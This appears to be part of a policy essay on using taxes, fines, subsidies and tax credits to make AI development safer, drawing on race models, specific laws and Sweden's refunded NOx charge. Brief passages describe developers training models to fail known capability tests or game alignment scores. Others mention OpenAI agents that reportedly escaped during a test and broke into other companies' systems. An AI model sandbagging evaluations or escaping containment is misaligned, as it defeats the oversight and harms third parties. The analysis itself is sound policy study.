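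An *audited risk score* would combine evidence from safety tests, security, monitoring and past incidents into an estimate of expected harm. It is the closest of the six to a tax on risk itself, because it can reward any precaution the auditor recognises, but it also depends most on the auditor. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will look for a lenient one, so the government would do better to assign auditors. Even with an honest auditor, developers will spend their money on whatever most improves their score. If the scoring method gives credit for the size of the safety team, companies will hire more people into it or move engineers there on paper. Faivre and Cen warn that methods for auditing AI are immature and that governments struggle to compete with companies for experts.

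*Capability evaluations* measure what a model can do, such as how much of a cyberattack it can carry out. A tax based on the results rewards developers for building weaker models or removing particular dangerous skills. It also rewards safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but only if testers leave them on. The score then misses the danger that someone will steal the model and remove the safeguards. A developer could lower its score by training the model to fail the test questions it knows about or, if it runs the tests itself, by making only a few half-hearted attempts to get the model to succeed. It could also split a dangerous skill between two models that each pass.

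*Training compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. It is relatively easy to check, since cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use and whether it is for training, according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). The tax rewards smaller training runs and more efficient methods. But a method that produces the same model with half the computing power halves the tax and leaves the danger unchanged. Developers could also reduce the tax by adapting a model someone else trained, or by training less and letting the finished model do more calculation for each answer. Exempting safety research would remove the perverse result in the table, but companies would then have a reason to label capability work as safety research.

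*Tokens* are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and most developers charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on token sales, mainly to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. As a safety measure, it would encourage shorter answers and fewer sales. Customers would pay more tax when a model reasoned at length about whether a request was dangerous. The tax would also miss systems that a developer uses only internally, including the OpenAI agents that escaped during a test. Another large gap is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses for use in their own products.

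Tokens are also a poor unit of measurement. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Under a fixed tax per token, a developer could pay less by packing more text into each token. It could also misreport the count, because only the developer sees everything the model generates. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count from outside, then fall back on average usage, and inspect the system from inside if both methods fail. They would apply the same rules to a developer that runs its own data centres, but that developer would then be checking itself.

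*Revenue* is easier to audit, because companies already report it. A revenue tax is higher on popular products, which may do more total harm if they are dangerous, but a company would owe the same tax on a dangerous model as on a harmless one that earned the same revenue. A developer would owe nothing on a dangerous model that it gave away or that caused a disaster before release. Companies that sell many products could also report less of their revenue as coming from AI, for example by including a chatbot in the price of office software.

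### Revenue multiplied by misalignment

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, try to keep the convenience of revenue while adding a measure of danger. Their proposed tax is

T = RM

where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is a misalignment score between 0 and 1. R stands for the size of the system's impact, and M for how far that impact departs from what people want. A perfectly aligned system owes nothing, while a completely misaligned one owes all its revenue. A developer with $20 billion of revenue would save $200 million by lowering its score by 0.01.

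To calculate M, Konya and colleagues would ask a representative sample of humanity to propose statements about the future they want and vote on one another's. An AI model would then predict the effects of a system's actions and compare them with the results of the vote. M is much broader than safety, since a harmless system could score badly for promoting a future that most people disliked. A system that people approved of could also still be easy to steal.

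Revenue is also a weak measure of possible harm. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could have an experimental model capable of as much damage as the product that earns $20 billion. If both had a score of 0.1, the start-up would owe $2 million and the larger company $2 billion, so the start-up would have one-thousandth of the incentive to improve its score.

Companies could lower M without making anything safer. They could train a model to give the answers that the scoring system favours. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that a bigger model could get a better "alignment" score without any safety work. Companies could also try to change the votes. Konya and colleagues recognise that giving public preferences so much influence creates a strong incentive to manipulate them, and they list protection against this as an unsolved problem.

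They also suggest making the tax rise faster than M, so that developers of the worst systems gain the most from improving them. For example, under T = RM², a developer that lowered its score from 0.8 to 0.7 would save 15 percent of its revenue, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 would save only 3 percent. They do not extend the proposal to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The harm from a misaligned superintelligence might have no upper limit, and they do not know what form an unlimited tax could take.

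### Does more expensive compute make AI safer?

A tax on compute might improve safety indirectly, by changing how developers divide their budgets. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this. Their developers buy computing power at the same price whether they use it for performance or for safety. A developer's chance of winning the market is its share of the total performance. Performance, P, and safety, S, follow these formulas:

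P = B × (performance compute)^β

S = A × (safety compute)^α × P^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves the results. The important number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The developer's chance of avoiding a disaster is S/(1 + S), or 80 percent when S = 4.

Now suppose a tax leads developers to halve both kinds of compute. Less safety compute lowers S by a factor of 2^α. Lower performance makes the system easier to control, which raises S by a factor of 2^(θβ). Safety therefore improves if θβ is greater than α, or

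θ > α/β

A compute tax makes AI safer when safety work cannot keep up with performance, but otherwise makes it more dangerous. For example, when α and β both equal 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Halving all compute then raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 85 percent if θ is 2, but lowers it to 77 percent if θ is 0.5.

In a real race, developers may also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues therefore searched numerically for the point at which neither of two identical developers would want to change its plans, and the same threshold held for all the values they tried. This is strong evidence about the model, though not a mathematical proof, and it is little evidence of the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which larger language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates, but avoiding offensive answers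 is a much easier problem than controlling a system that can hack its way out of a test.

Developers in the model also cannot leave the race, and the prize for winning is fixed. A real tax could drive some companies out or make the market less attractive. Either would change the result, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found when they varied the number of firms and their resources.

### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

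If raising the price of compute has uncertain effects, a government might instead subsidise compute for the developer that seems most careful. Jensen and colleagues find that this can make a disaster more likely. The subsidised developer buys more performance as well as more safety, so its rival falls behind and skimps on safety to catch up. The careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for the added danger from its rival.

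Subsidising the less careful developer can give a better result. If it leads the race, it feels less pressure to rush and can do more safety work. The careful developer falls behind but is less willing to take risks to catch up. In one of the paper's examples, one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. Total safety is higher when the less worried developer gets the discount, whatever the value of θ. In another example, where safety is easier to produce and performance is harder, subsidising the careful developer is better when θ is high.

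How much developers disagree about the difficulty of safety also matters. Jensen and colleagues consider a developer that knows how difficult safety is and a rival that underestimates the difficulty. If the rival is only somewhat too optimistic, subsidising the informed developer may be worse than subsidising the rival. If the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, subsidising the informed developer is better, because the rival would spend little of any subsidy on safety. This last result fails if the system built by the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, as it probably could in reality.

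A very large subsidy works in almost every case. When one developer's compute is nearly free, its rivals cannot compete, and it can win easily while spending heavily on safety. In the model, this brings the probability of disaster close to zero, but the result assumes that the developer sees no benefit in more performance once it is sure to win. Such a subsidy also amounts to the government creating a monopoly. Smaller subsidies are riskier because rivals may try to catch up instead of dropping out.

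These results also count against taxing developers differently according to their reputation. A surcharge on the careless developer's compute gives its rival the same kind of advantage as a subsidy would, and could provoke the same corner-cutting. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the model, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for any developer that passes a safety audit would probably work much better, because a developer that is behind could lower its costs by becoming safer. The audit would have to measure safety well enough that becoming safer was easier than faking a pass.

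## Penalties for unsafe acceleration

Developers that paid for all the harm they caused would still race too fast. In the earlier example of two developers racing for a prize worth 100, each unit of speed costs its developer 1 and does 1 of harm to outsiders. Without a tax, their total speed, X, is 50, but the best total for society is 10.

Suppose the government charges t for each unit of speed. When the developers are level, one more unit adds 50/X to a developer's expected winnings, and it now costs 1 + t. Both speed up until the two amounts are equal, so

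X = 50/(1 + t)

A tax of 1 covers the outside harm but only cuts the total speed to 25. Reaching 10 takes a tax of 4.

| Tax per unit of speed | Total speed | Outside harm | Tax revenue | Each developer's expected profit | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | −21.8 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 26.1 |

The tax of 4 consists of 1 for the harm and 3 to correct the rush for the prize. At a total speed of 10, one more unit of speed adds 5 to a developer's expected winnings but only 2 to the value of progress. The other 3 benefits the developer but not society. The harm tax alone is still worth having, since it recovers about three-quarters of society's loss from the race.

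The tax does not change the developers' profits, because each still spends 25 in total. Without a tax, a developer spends all 25 on speed. With a tax of 4, it spends 5 on speed and pays 20 to the government. This result depends on the prize being fixed and on every unit of speed costing the same. Each developer's expected profit is a quarter of the prize, so a tax that made the prize smaller would reduce profits in proportion. A tax would also reduce profits if each extra unit of speed cost more than the last. For example, if a speed of x cost x²/50, untaxed developers would still choose a speed of 25, but each would expect a profit of 37.5. A tax that slowed them to 5 each would lower that profit to 25.5.

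The government can set the harm part of the tax by knowing only the harm, but the rest depends on the prize and the number of rivals. With a prize of 100, bringing total speed down to 10 would require a tax of 6.5 for four developers and 8 for ten. Two developers competing for a prize of 200 would require a tax of 9. Nobody knows what winning the AI race is worth, so a government could easily misjudge the prize by a factor of two.

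### The rush to release

Companies can also race by releasing a system before it is ready. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose systems become better and safer with development time. After time t, a system has quality q = 1 − e^(−t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. The system is worth q to customers and does (1 − q)² of harm to outsiders. The firm that releases first gets 70 percent of the market, and the other gets 30 percent. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent per unit of time.

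In this example, a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64, so ignoring the effects on outsiders does little damage by itself. Competition does far more damage, because each firm wants to release just before the other. The first release moves earlier until 70 percent of the market for a poor system is worth no more than 30 percent of the market for a good one later. That happens at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

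Qi finds that a tax equal to the harm delays the release to 0.78 and closes 54 percent of the gap between the unregulated outcome and the best one. The tax makes a poor system less profitable, but releasing first still brings the larger market share. A minimum quality standard eliminates the rush by forbidding any release before 2.64.

One step in this argument is wrong. Qi has both firms release together at 0.38, split the market and earn 0.153 each, but either firm would earn more (0.215) by letting its rival go first and waiting until 2.40. The paper's first lemma also rules out a joint early release. The table compares the published results with what the same numbers imply when the second firm makes its best reply.

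| Policy | Release time of both firms, as published | Welfare, as published | Release times if the second firm waits | Welfare if the second firm waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.59 | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.06 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.78 and 2.54 | 0.41 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.71 | 2.64 for both | 0.71 |

The correction halves the cost of the race, because only one firm releases a bad system. The main conclusion does not change, since the tax still closes 54 percent of the gap and the standard still closes all of it.

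Raising the tax on harm would be a clumsy way to delay the first firm until 2.64. By then a system does very little harm, so even a large multiple of that harm is a small charge. The tax would have to be more than 100 times the harm, and the second firm would then wait until about 4, which is much too late. In the two-developer example, a tax of four times the harm was enough because it fell directly on speed.

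A standard that is set too low may also leave society worse off than no standard. Qi claims that any standard between the unregulated quality and the ideal one improves welfare, but this fails when the second firm can wait. Suppose the regulator allows releases from time 0.65. Each firm earns 0.224 if both release at that point, slightly more than the 0.215 from waiting, so both release then. The result is two immature systems instead of one, and welfare falls from 0.06 without the standard to −0.06 with it.

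Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period gives customers less developed systems if firms must freeze their models when they submit them for review, because firms will submit earlier to keep their place in the queue. The paper's equations do not support this. In them, the waiting period reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same percentage, so firms submit at the same time as before. Quality stays the same, and both the benefits and the harms arrive later. Qi accepts that quality rises if firms can keep improving their models during the wait.

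### How large a fine has to be

A standard restrains a firm only if breaking it is unprofitable. In Qi's example, a firm earns 0.357 if it and its rival both meet the standard. If it broke the standard and released at 2.40 while its rival complied, it would earn 0.501. Even if the firm were certain to be caught, the fine would have to exceed 0.144, or about 40 percent of what it earns by complying.

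Usually a company has some chance of getting away with it. A fine deters a company that cares about its average profit only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by skipping a required safety test, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out. The fine must exceed $10 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. A fine of $2 billion, equal to the gain, would leave the developer with an expected profit of $1.6 billion. Better detection reduces the fine needed. With a 50 percent chance of detection, anything above $4 billion is enough. At 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion, more than Anthropic had on hand in October 2026.

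A race raises the gain from cheating. If two developers competing for a prize of 100 agreed to slow to a speed of 5 each, either could gain about 15 by secretly speeding up. With a 20 percent chance of detection, deterring this would take a fine of about 76, three times what each developer expects to earn from an unrestrained race.

Both numbers in the condition are hard to know. The developer can estimate its own gain, but the regulator doesn't see that gain or the violations it misses. If the rule is vague, setting every fine very high might lead a careful company to avoid useful work for fear of making an honest mistake.

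### Maximum fines in the EU, California and New York

Three laws that apply to the most advanced models set very different maximum fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Start date | Largest gain it deters at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | August 2026 for fines | About $200 million, for a company with turnover of $33 billion |
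| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 | $200,000, then $600,000 |

These are the amounts and dates in the laws as adopted, except for New York's, which the governor and legislators agreed on when she signed the bill in December 2025. The legislature had first passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The EU's best-known figure, 7 percent of turnover, applies to banned uses such as social scoring, not to a developer that neglects its duties on model safety.

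In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every 16 minutes, so a single California fine would hardly affect it. At that pace, its annual turnover would be about $33 billion, and the largest EU fine, at 3 percent of turnover, would be about $1 billion. That is a large fine, but a tenth of the $10 billion that the $2 billion example requires. A 3 percent fine would reach $10 billion only for a company with turnover above $330 billion.

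Turnover is also an awkward basis for capping fines. A young developer with a dangerous model and few customers may be racing for enormous future profits, but if 3 percent of its current turnover is less than €15 million, its fine is capped at €15 million.

The penalties in the American laws are not based on the risk of a disaster. Qi describes SB 53 as requiring disclosure instead of quality tests, and the law's penalties are mostly for failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report a serious incident, or making false statements. A developer can usually meet these requirements at little cost, so a modest fine may be enough to make it comply. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer for not following its own framework. If the framework required the developer to hold back a valuable model, a $1 million fine would not make it do so.

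A company caught breaking the rules risks more than a single fine. It may have committed several violations, and it can also lose customers or face a lawsuit. The European Commission can order a model off the market, and losing the European market even briefly could cost a leading developer more than the fine. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which should raise the chance of detection. Still, the fines in the two state laws are too small to deter a company that thinks breaking the rules will help it win.

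### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's tax proposal

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code both to reward AI safety and to penalize those who neglect it. Their 2025 draft had four parts, and Narotzki gives the most detailed account of them.

The research credits would lower taxes for companies that spend money on safety. Qualifying work would include alignment research, testing against attacks, methods for understanding how models reach their answers, and training staff in secure design. Companies could also deduct the cost of safety investments sooner, and some would receive direct subsidies. The credits are modeled on the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases so rare that the drugs would otherwise be unprofitable.

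The consumer credits would go to people and businesses that buy AI products meeting recognised safety standards, much as governments have subsidised electric cars and efficient appliances. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) suggests a credit of, say, 10 percent on each token from a certified model.

The penalties would escalate for developers that failed to meet safety standards. A company would pay a tax surcharge for preventable risks, for example if it deployed a system that caused foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. It would also have to repay earlier tax benefits, known as recapture, if its systems later failed badly. The government would spend the penalty money on independent safety research and better safety tests.

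The abstract of the draft, reproduced by TaxProf Blog, lists "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as one of four mechanisms. The abstract of the published 2026 article lists only three: the research credit, the consumer incentives, and public safety projects funded by recapture from unsafe developers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel now present the plan as a way to improve safety without giving China an advantage, and stress that it need not make capability research unprofitable.

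Arbel would put rewards first partly for political reasons. US policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist mandates, but a tax credit imposes no costs on American companies and does not slow them down. He also argues that rewards could produce the safety methods and tests that later rules would need. These arguments are sensible, but companies will still race to build more capable AI if capability research stays as profitable as before and nothing slows development.

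In the two-developer example, at a total speed of 10, a developer that gives up one more unit of speed loses 5 in expected winnings and saves 1 in costs, so a government would have to offer it 4 to slow down. If one unit of safety work costs 1, a 25 percent credit pays only 0.25. Research credits can therefore help pay for safety work that runs alongside development, such as studying how models reason, but they are much too small to persuade developers to slow down.

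Arbel points out that the orphan drug credit also went to rich companies, and worked because it changed where they spent their next dollar. He says OpenAI's safety team got only 1 or 2 percent of the company's computing power after being promised 20 percent, which is the kind of decision a credit might change. The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a drug company must win approval for a particular medicine before selling it, whereas no regulator certifies that a piece of alignment research has worked. Narotzki says Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later.

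Companies can relabel other work to fit broad categories. Arbel argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company could profit from the subsidy without diverting it. If it reclassified $1 billion of ordinary reliability work as safety research, a 25 percent credit would pay it $250 million for work it was going to do anyway. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose audits to guard against this.

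The consumer credit could be the strongest penalty in the plan. With a 10 percent credit, customers of a certified developer with $20 billion in sales would receive $2 billion a year. If the developer lost its certificate, it would have to cut its prices or lose some of those customers. That threat is far larger than any fine in SB 53, and it also applies to foreign developers that sell in the United States. However, it depends on meaningful certification standards, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

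Recapture is a weak deterrent because it can take back only the credits a company has claimed. A developer that did no safety research and received no credits would lose nothing. A company that had claimed $500 million and faced a 20 percent chance of detection would expect to lose $100 million, far less than a $2 billion gain. The surcharges would have to deter that company, but they have lost their prominence.

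Conditions on a tax credit would at least give the tax authority specific requirements to enforce. ARI, the advocacy group behind the proposed 25 percent credit, would require each company claiming it to publish and maintain a safety policy covering risk assessment, security, incident response and human oversight. The tax authority could prove a clear breach of that policy more easily than a general lack of care.

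### When penalties stop useful work

A government that does not know how dangerous a technology is may punish companies for risks worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues study this problem in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). They use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. In their model, developers race to build AI, and each either takes safety precautions throughout or ignores them. Developers that ignore them move faster, but if one of them wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

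Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, and p is the chance of a disaster. Two unsafe developers collect the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. As a pair, they do better by being unsafe if

1.5 × (1 − p) > 1

which means p below 33 percent. An individual developer's calculation is different, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. Against an even mix of rivals, a safe developer wins a quarter of the prize on average. An unsafe developer wins three-quarters of it, 1.5 times as quickly, so unsafe development spreads as long as 1.125 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.25. That is true up to a risk of 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers are drawn into taking risks that leave them all worse off, and this is the range where penalties can help.

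The penalty in the model is a loss of speed. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself by doing so. Han and colleagues find that this generally reduces unsafe development in the middle range, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. But when punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses fast development at risks below 33 percent, where the developers as a group would be better off taking the risk.

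Rewards do not have this side effect in the model. In the middle range, they usually reduce unsafe development less than punishment does, although very effective rewards can reduce it more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, and strong penalties when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their recommendation gives some support to Arbel's preference for starting with credits.

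The support is weaker than it looks because the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. In the model, "useful innovation" means innovation that benefits the developers. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize, the two developers' combined gain from being unsafe would turn negative at a disaster risk of 17 percent instead of 33 percent. If the harm were ten times the value of the prize, the threshold would be 3 percent. A penalty that looks excessive in the model could therefore be too lenient for a technology that endangers the public.

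*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) partly defends the model's assumption, arguing that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That could be true of a product that fails its customers, but it does not fit the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which hurt other companies.

In their model, Han and colleagues also tried taking away an unsafe developer's earnings for any round in which it was caught. Their results did not change, because the prize is so much larger than the earnings along the way that only speed matters. A fine based on current turnover could fail for the same reason, whereas an order to stop training delays the developer.

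### Punishing broken promises

One way to avoid punishing useful risks is to punish only companies that promised not to take them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this approach in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, where each pair of developers can agree in advance to work safely. If a developer signs and then breaks the agreement, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to sign faces no penalty.

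When the risk is low, most developers in the model decline to sign and keep working fast. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish partners who cheat. At higher risks, developers work safely even without an agreement. The regulator does not have to know which of these cases applies, because developers choose for themselves whether to sign. But the scheme needs effective punishment, because otherwise some developers sign to exploit partners who keep their word.

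The model again omits outsiders, and the omission is more serious here. A company whose system was fairly safe for itself but dangerous for the public would not sign, so the scheme would not apply to it. Voluntary commitments can stop developers from harming one another, but only a compulsory charge or rule can bind a developer that prefers not to commit.

Actual promises have also been easy to withdraw. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling its models or delay their release when safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In Qi's model, a binding promise by both firms to wait until 2.40 yields welfare of 0.70, against 0.71 under the ideal standard, while an unenforced promise has no effect. SB 53 provides limited enforcement by penalising developers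 that ignore their published frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its framework before breaking it.

### How people respond in a laboratory race

All these models assume that developers respond to incentives roughly as the mathematics predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, a safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or half of it in a tie.

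Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings. The chance of this loss depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For a player, this works much like a penalty that takes away the whole gain.

The planned comparison found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although the study's game theory predicted that players would be much more cautious at 90 percent. Players chose the unsafe option more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. The threat of loss may therefore have had some effect, but raising an already severe threat seems to have had little.

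The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. The players were also individuals playing for small sums, with no lawyers, shareholders or outside victims to consider.

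If companies behave as they do in the model by Jensen and co-authors, a surcharge that pushes an offender behind its rivals could lead it to cut more corners. That would be less likely if the surcharge ended as soon as the company fixed the problem. Prompt and visible enforcement would also matter, because a developer that sees a rival stopped for skipping a test has less reason to skip its own.

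## What to do with the revenue

In the two-developer example, a tax of 4 per unit of speed cuts the total speed from 50 to 10 and raises 40 for the government. The developers slow down because each unit costs them more, so they would slow down just as much whether the government gave the 40 to households, spent it on research or paid off debt.

The exception is a refund that depends on a developer's own payment. Suppose the government splits the revenue equally between the two developers. A developer that speeds up by one unit pays 4 more in tax, but its refund rises by 2. It therefore acts as if the tax were 2, and the total speed settles at 50/(1 + 2), or 16.7. With n developers, each gets back 1/n of whatever it pays, so the effective rate of a tax t is

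t × (1 − 1/n)

Four developers would face three-quarters of the official rate, and ten would face nine-tenths.

The government could make up for this by doubling the tax to 8. Or it could keep the tax at 4 and pay each developer what its rival paid, so that no developer's refund depends on its own speed. With more than two developers, it would divide each one's payment among the others.

| Tax per unit of speed | Who gets the revenue | Effective tax | Total speed | Each developer's expected profit |
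|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No revenue | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | The public | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | The developers, in equal parts | 2 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| 8 | The developers, in equal parts | 4 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | Each developer gets its rival's payment | 4 | 10 | 45 |

If both developers agreed to slow to a speed of 5 and kept their word, each would earn a profit of 45. A refunded tax gives them the same profit without requiring them to trust each other, so they have good reason to prefer it to the untaxed race. However, outsiders still suffer 10 of harm and get none of the revenue.

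A badly chosen refund can undo the tax. If the government refunded the revenue in proportion to speed, each developer would get back what it had paid, and the total speed would return to 50.

### Paying the public or funding research

An equal payment to every citizen would give the money to the people who bear the risk. The developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of doing $2 trillion of harm would owe $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each of 340 million Americans. That is fair compensation for the average risk, but it would cover little of the loss if a disaster happened. The disaster would cost each American about $5,900 on average, and ten years of payments would have come to $59.

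Spending the revenue on public safety research could reduce the harm itself. Developers have too little reason to pay for research that also protects their rivals' customers. Arbel points out that a firm that shares a safety breakthrough bears the cost while its competitors use it for free.

Tax revenue is a poor guide to how much research to fund, though. Suppose research could eliminate all the outside harm in the two-developer example. Society could then accept a total speed of 20 and would be about 14 better off. The tax raises 40, so spending all of it on research would waste at least 26 even if the research succeeded completely. The revenue is large because only a quarter of the tax covers the harm, while the rest corrects the rush for the prize. With other numbers, the revenue could be far too small.

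Earmarking, which reserves revenue for a stated purpose, ties the research budget to what the tax raises. If developers slowed down or became safer, the budget would shrink, even if the remaining problems cost just as much to solve. A government that wants good research should decide how much to fund based on the value of the research, and treat the tax as one source of money among others.

### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

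For more than 30 years, Sweden has refunded a charge to the firms that pay it. In 1992 it began charging large combustion plants 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides (NOx) they emitted. These gases acidify lakes and damage lungs. Nearly all the money goes back to the same plants, in proportion to the useful energy each one produces. Plants that emit less than average per unit of energy get back more than they paid, and the others get back less.

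According to *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010), refunding the revenue solved two problems. The charge covered only large plants because measuring NOx continuously was too expensive for small ones, and an ordinary tax would have put the large plants at a disadvantage. The refund also let the government set a high rate without strong resistance from industry.

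The rate is now 50 kronor per kilogram emitted. In 2024 the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). A plant that produced 100,000 MWh and emitted the average 0.176 kilograms per MWh paid 880,000 kronor and got back 861,000. A plant with the same output that emitted 0.1 kilograms per MWh paid 500,000 kronor and got the same refund, so it gained 361,000.

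Average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in the first three years, and by 2007 they had halved, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. They were 171 in 2015 and 176 in 2024, and the agency says the decline has stalled. Energy output from the plants in the scheme rose by 77 percent between 1992 and 2007, partly because smaller plants joined, so total emissions hardly changed over that period.

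The charge was only one of several causes of the reductions. Sweden had set emission limits for individual plants since 1988, and the OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* lists stricter standards, cleaner fuels and better technology alongside the charge as reasons for the decline in air pollution since the mid-2010s. The best evidence that the charge mattered is that NOx from industrial combustion has halved since 1990, while NOx from other industrial processes, which are exempt, has fallen by only about 18 percent. The agency suggests that the lack of an incentive explains the difference, although process emissions may also be harder to cut.

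Some of the reductions came from measurement alone. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that about a third of the reductions in the first five years cost little or nothing, because plants that had to monitor their emissions found they could cut them by adjusting the combustion. Pulp and paper plants did not respond as economic theory predicts. In 1996, they emitted 336 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, when the cheapest choice for them would have been 250. Managers may have given energy less attention because it was a side concern in that industry.

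The charge also increased other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, because some methods of cutting NOx produce more of them. This extra pollution made up about 23 percent of the scheme's total cost. A charge on an AI safety score could easily have a similar effect, leading developers to reduce the risks the score measures in ways that increase other risks.

#### Would it work for AI developers?

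Swedish plants compete in a crowded field. No single owner has ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy in the scheme. This matters because a refund based on output weakens the charge most for the largest firms. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, showed that a firm with a share s of total output faces an effective rate of

t × (1 − s)

The largest Swedish owner therefore faced at least 88 percent of the official rate, but a leading AI developer would face much less. The safety measure in the earlier example costs $0.5 billion a year and lowers a developer's tax by $1 billion. If the government refunded the tax in proportion to sales, a developer with 10 percent of sales would lose $0.1 billion of its refund by adopting the measure. Its net tax would still fall by $0.9 billion, which is more than the measure costs, so it would adopt it. A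 developer with 60 percent of sales would reduce its net tax by only $0.4 billion and would refuse. Fischer (2003) points out in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* that a monopolist would save nothing.

Fischer compares this with a refund at a fixed rate per unit of output. If firms take the rate as given, each firm faces the full charge regardless of its size. For AI, the government could announce the refund per dollar of sales in advance and accept that the scheme might run a small surplus or deficit.

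A fixed rate would not remove the other drawback, that the refund rewards output. This hardly mattered in Sweden, because Sterner and Höglund estimated that a tax without a refund, at the same rate, would have reduced energy output by only 2 or 3 percent. With advanced AI, slower growth could be a large part of the benefit, and a refund based on sales would pay developers to grow.

Output refunds can also attract firms that don't contribute to the problem. A company selling a harmless spam filter would owe almost no tax on risk, so it would want to join the scheme for the refund. The Swedish agency decides which plants may join, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

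The greatest difference is that Sweden charges for kilograms of gas, which instruments can measure, whereas no instrument measures the risk from an AI model. Sweden's rule for plants that fail to meet its measurement requirements would still be worth copying. Such a plant must report a calculated figure that is higher than its real emissions are likely to be. Similarly, an AI developer that refused an audit could owe tax at the rate for the most dangerous models, which would give it a reason to agree to one.

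### Tax credits for safety work

Norway refunds its NOx charge according to how much each firm spends on cutting emissions. A tax credit for AI safety also rewards spending instead of results.

In March 2025, the advocacy group ARI began pressing Republicans in Congress to put its 25 percent credit into that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, except where publishing them would be dangerous. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

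The first condition is meant to avoid paying for work that companies already do, but it may not work as intended. Suppose a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million and keeps it there. If the credit applies only to the increase over the previous year, the company gets $5 million once and nothing afterwards. It could earn $10 million every second year, for the same average spending, by alternating between $100 million and $140 million. If the credit instead applies to all safety spending in any year when that spending rises, the company gets $30 million for an increase of $20 million.

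A developer that doubled its whole research budget would qualify for a large credit even if it still spent 16 times as much on capability as on safety. Requiring safety to take up a larger share of research spending would better serve the credit's purpose.
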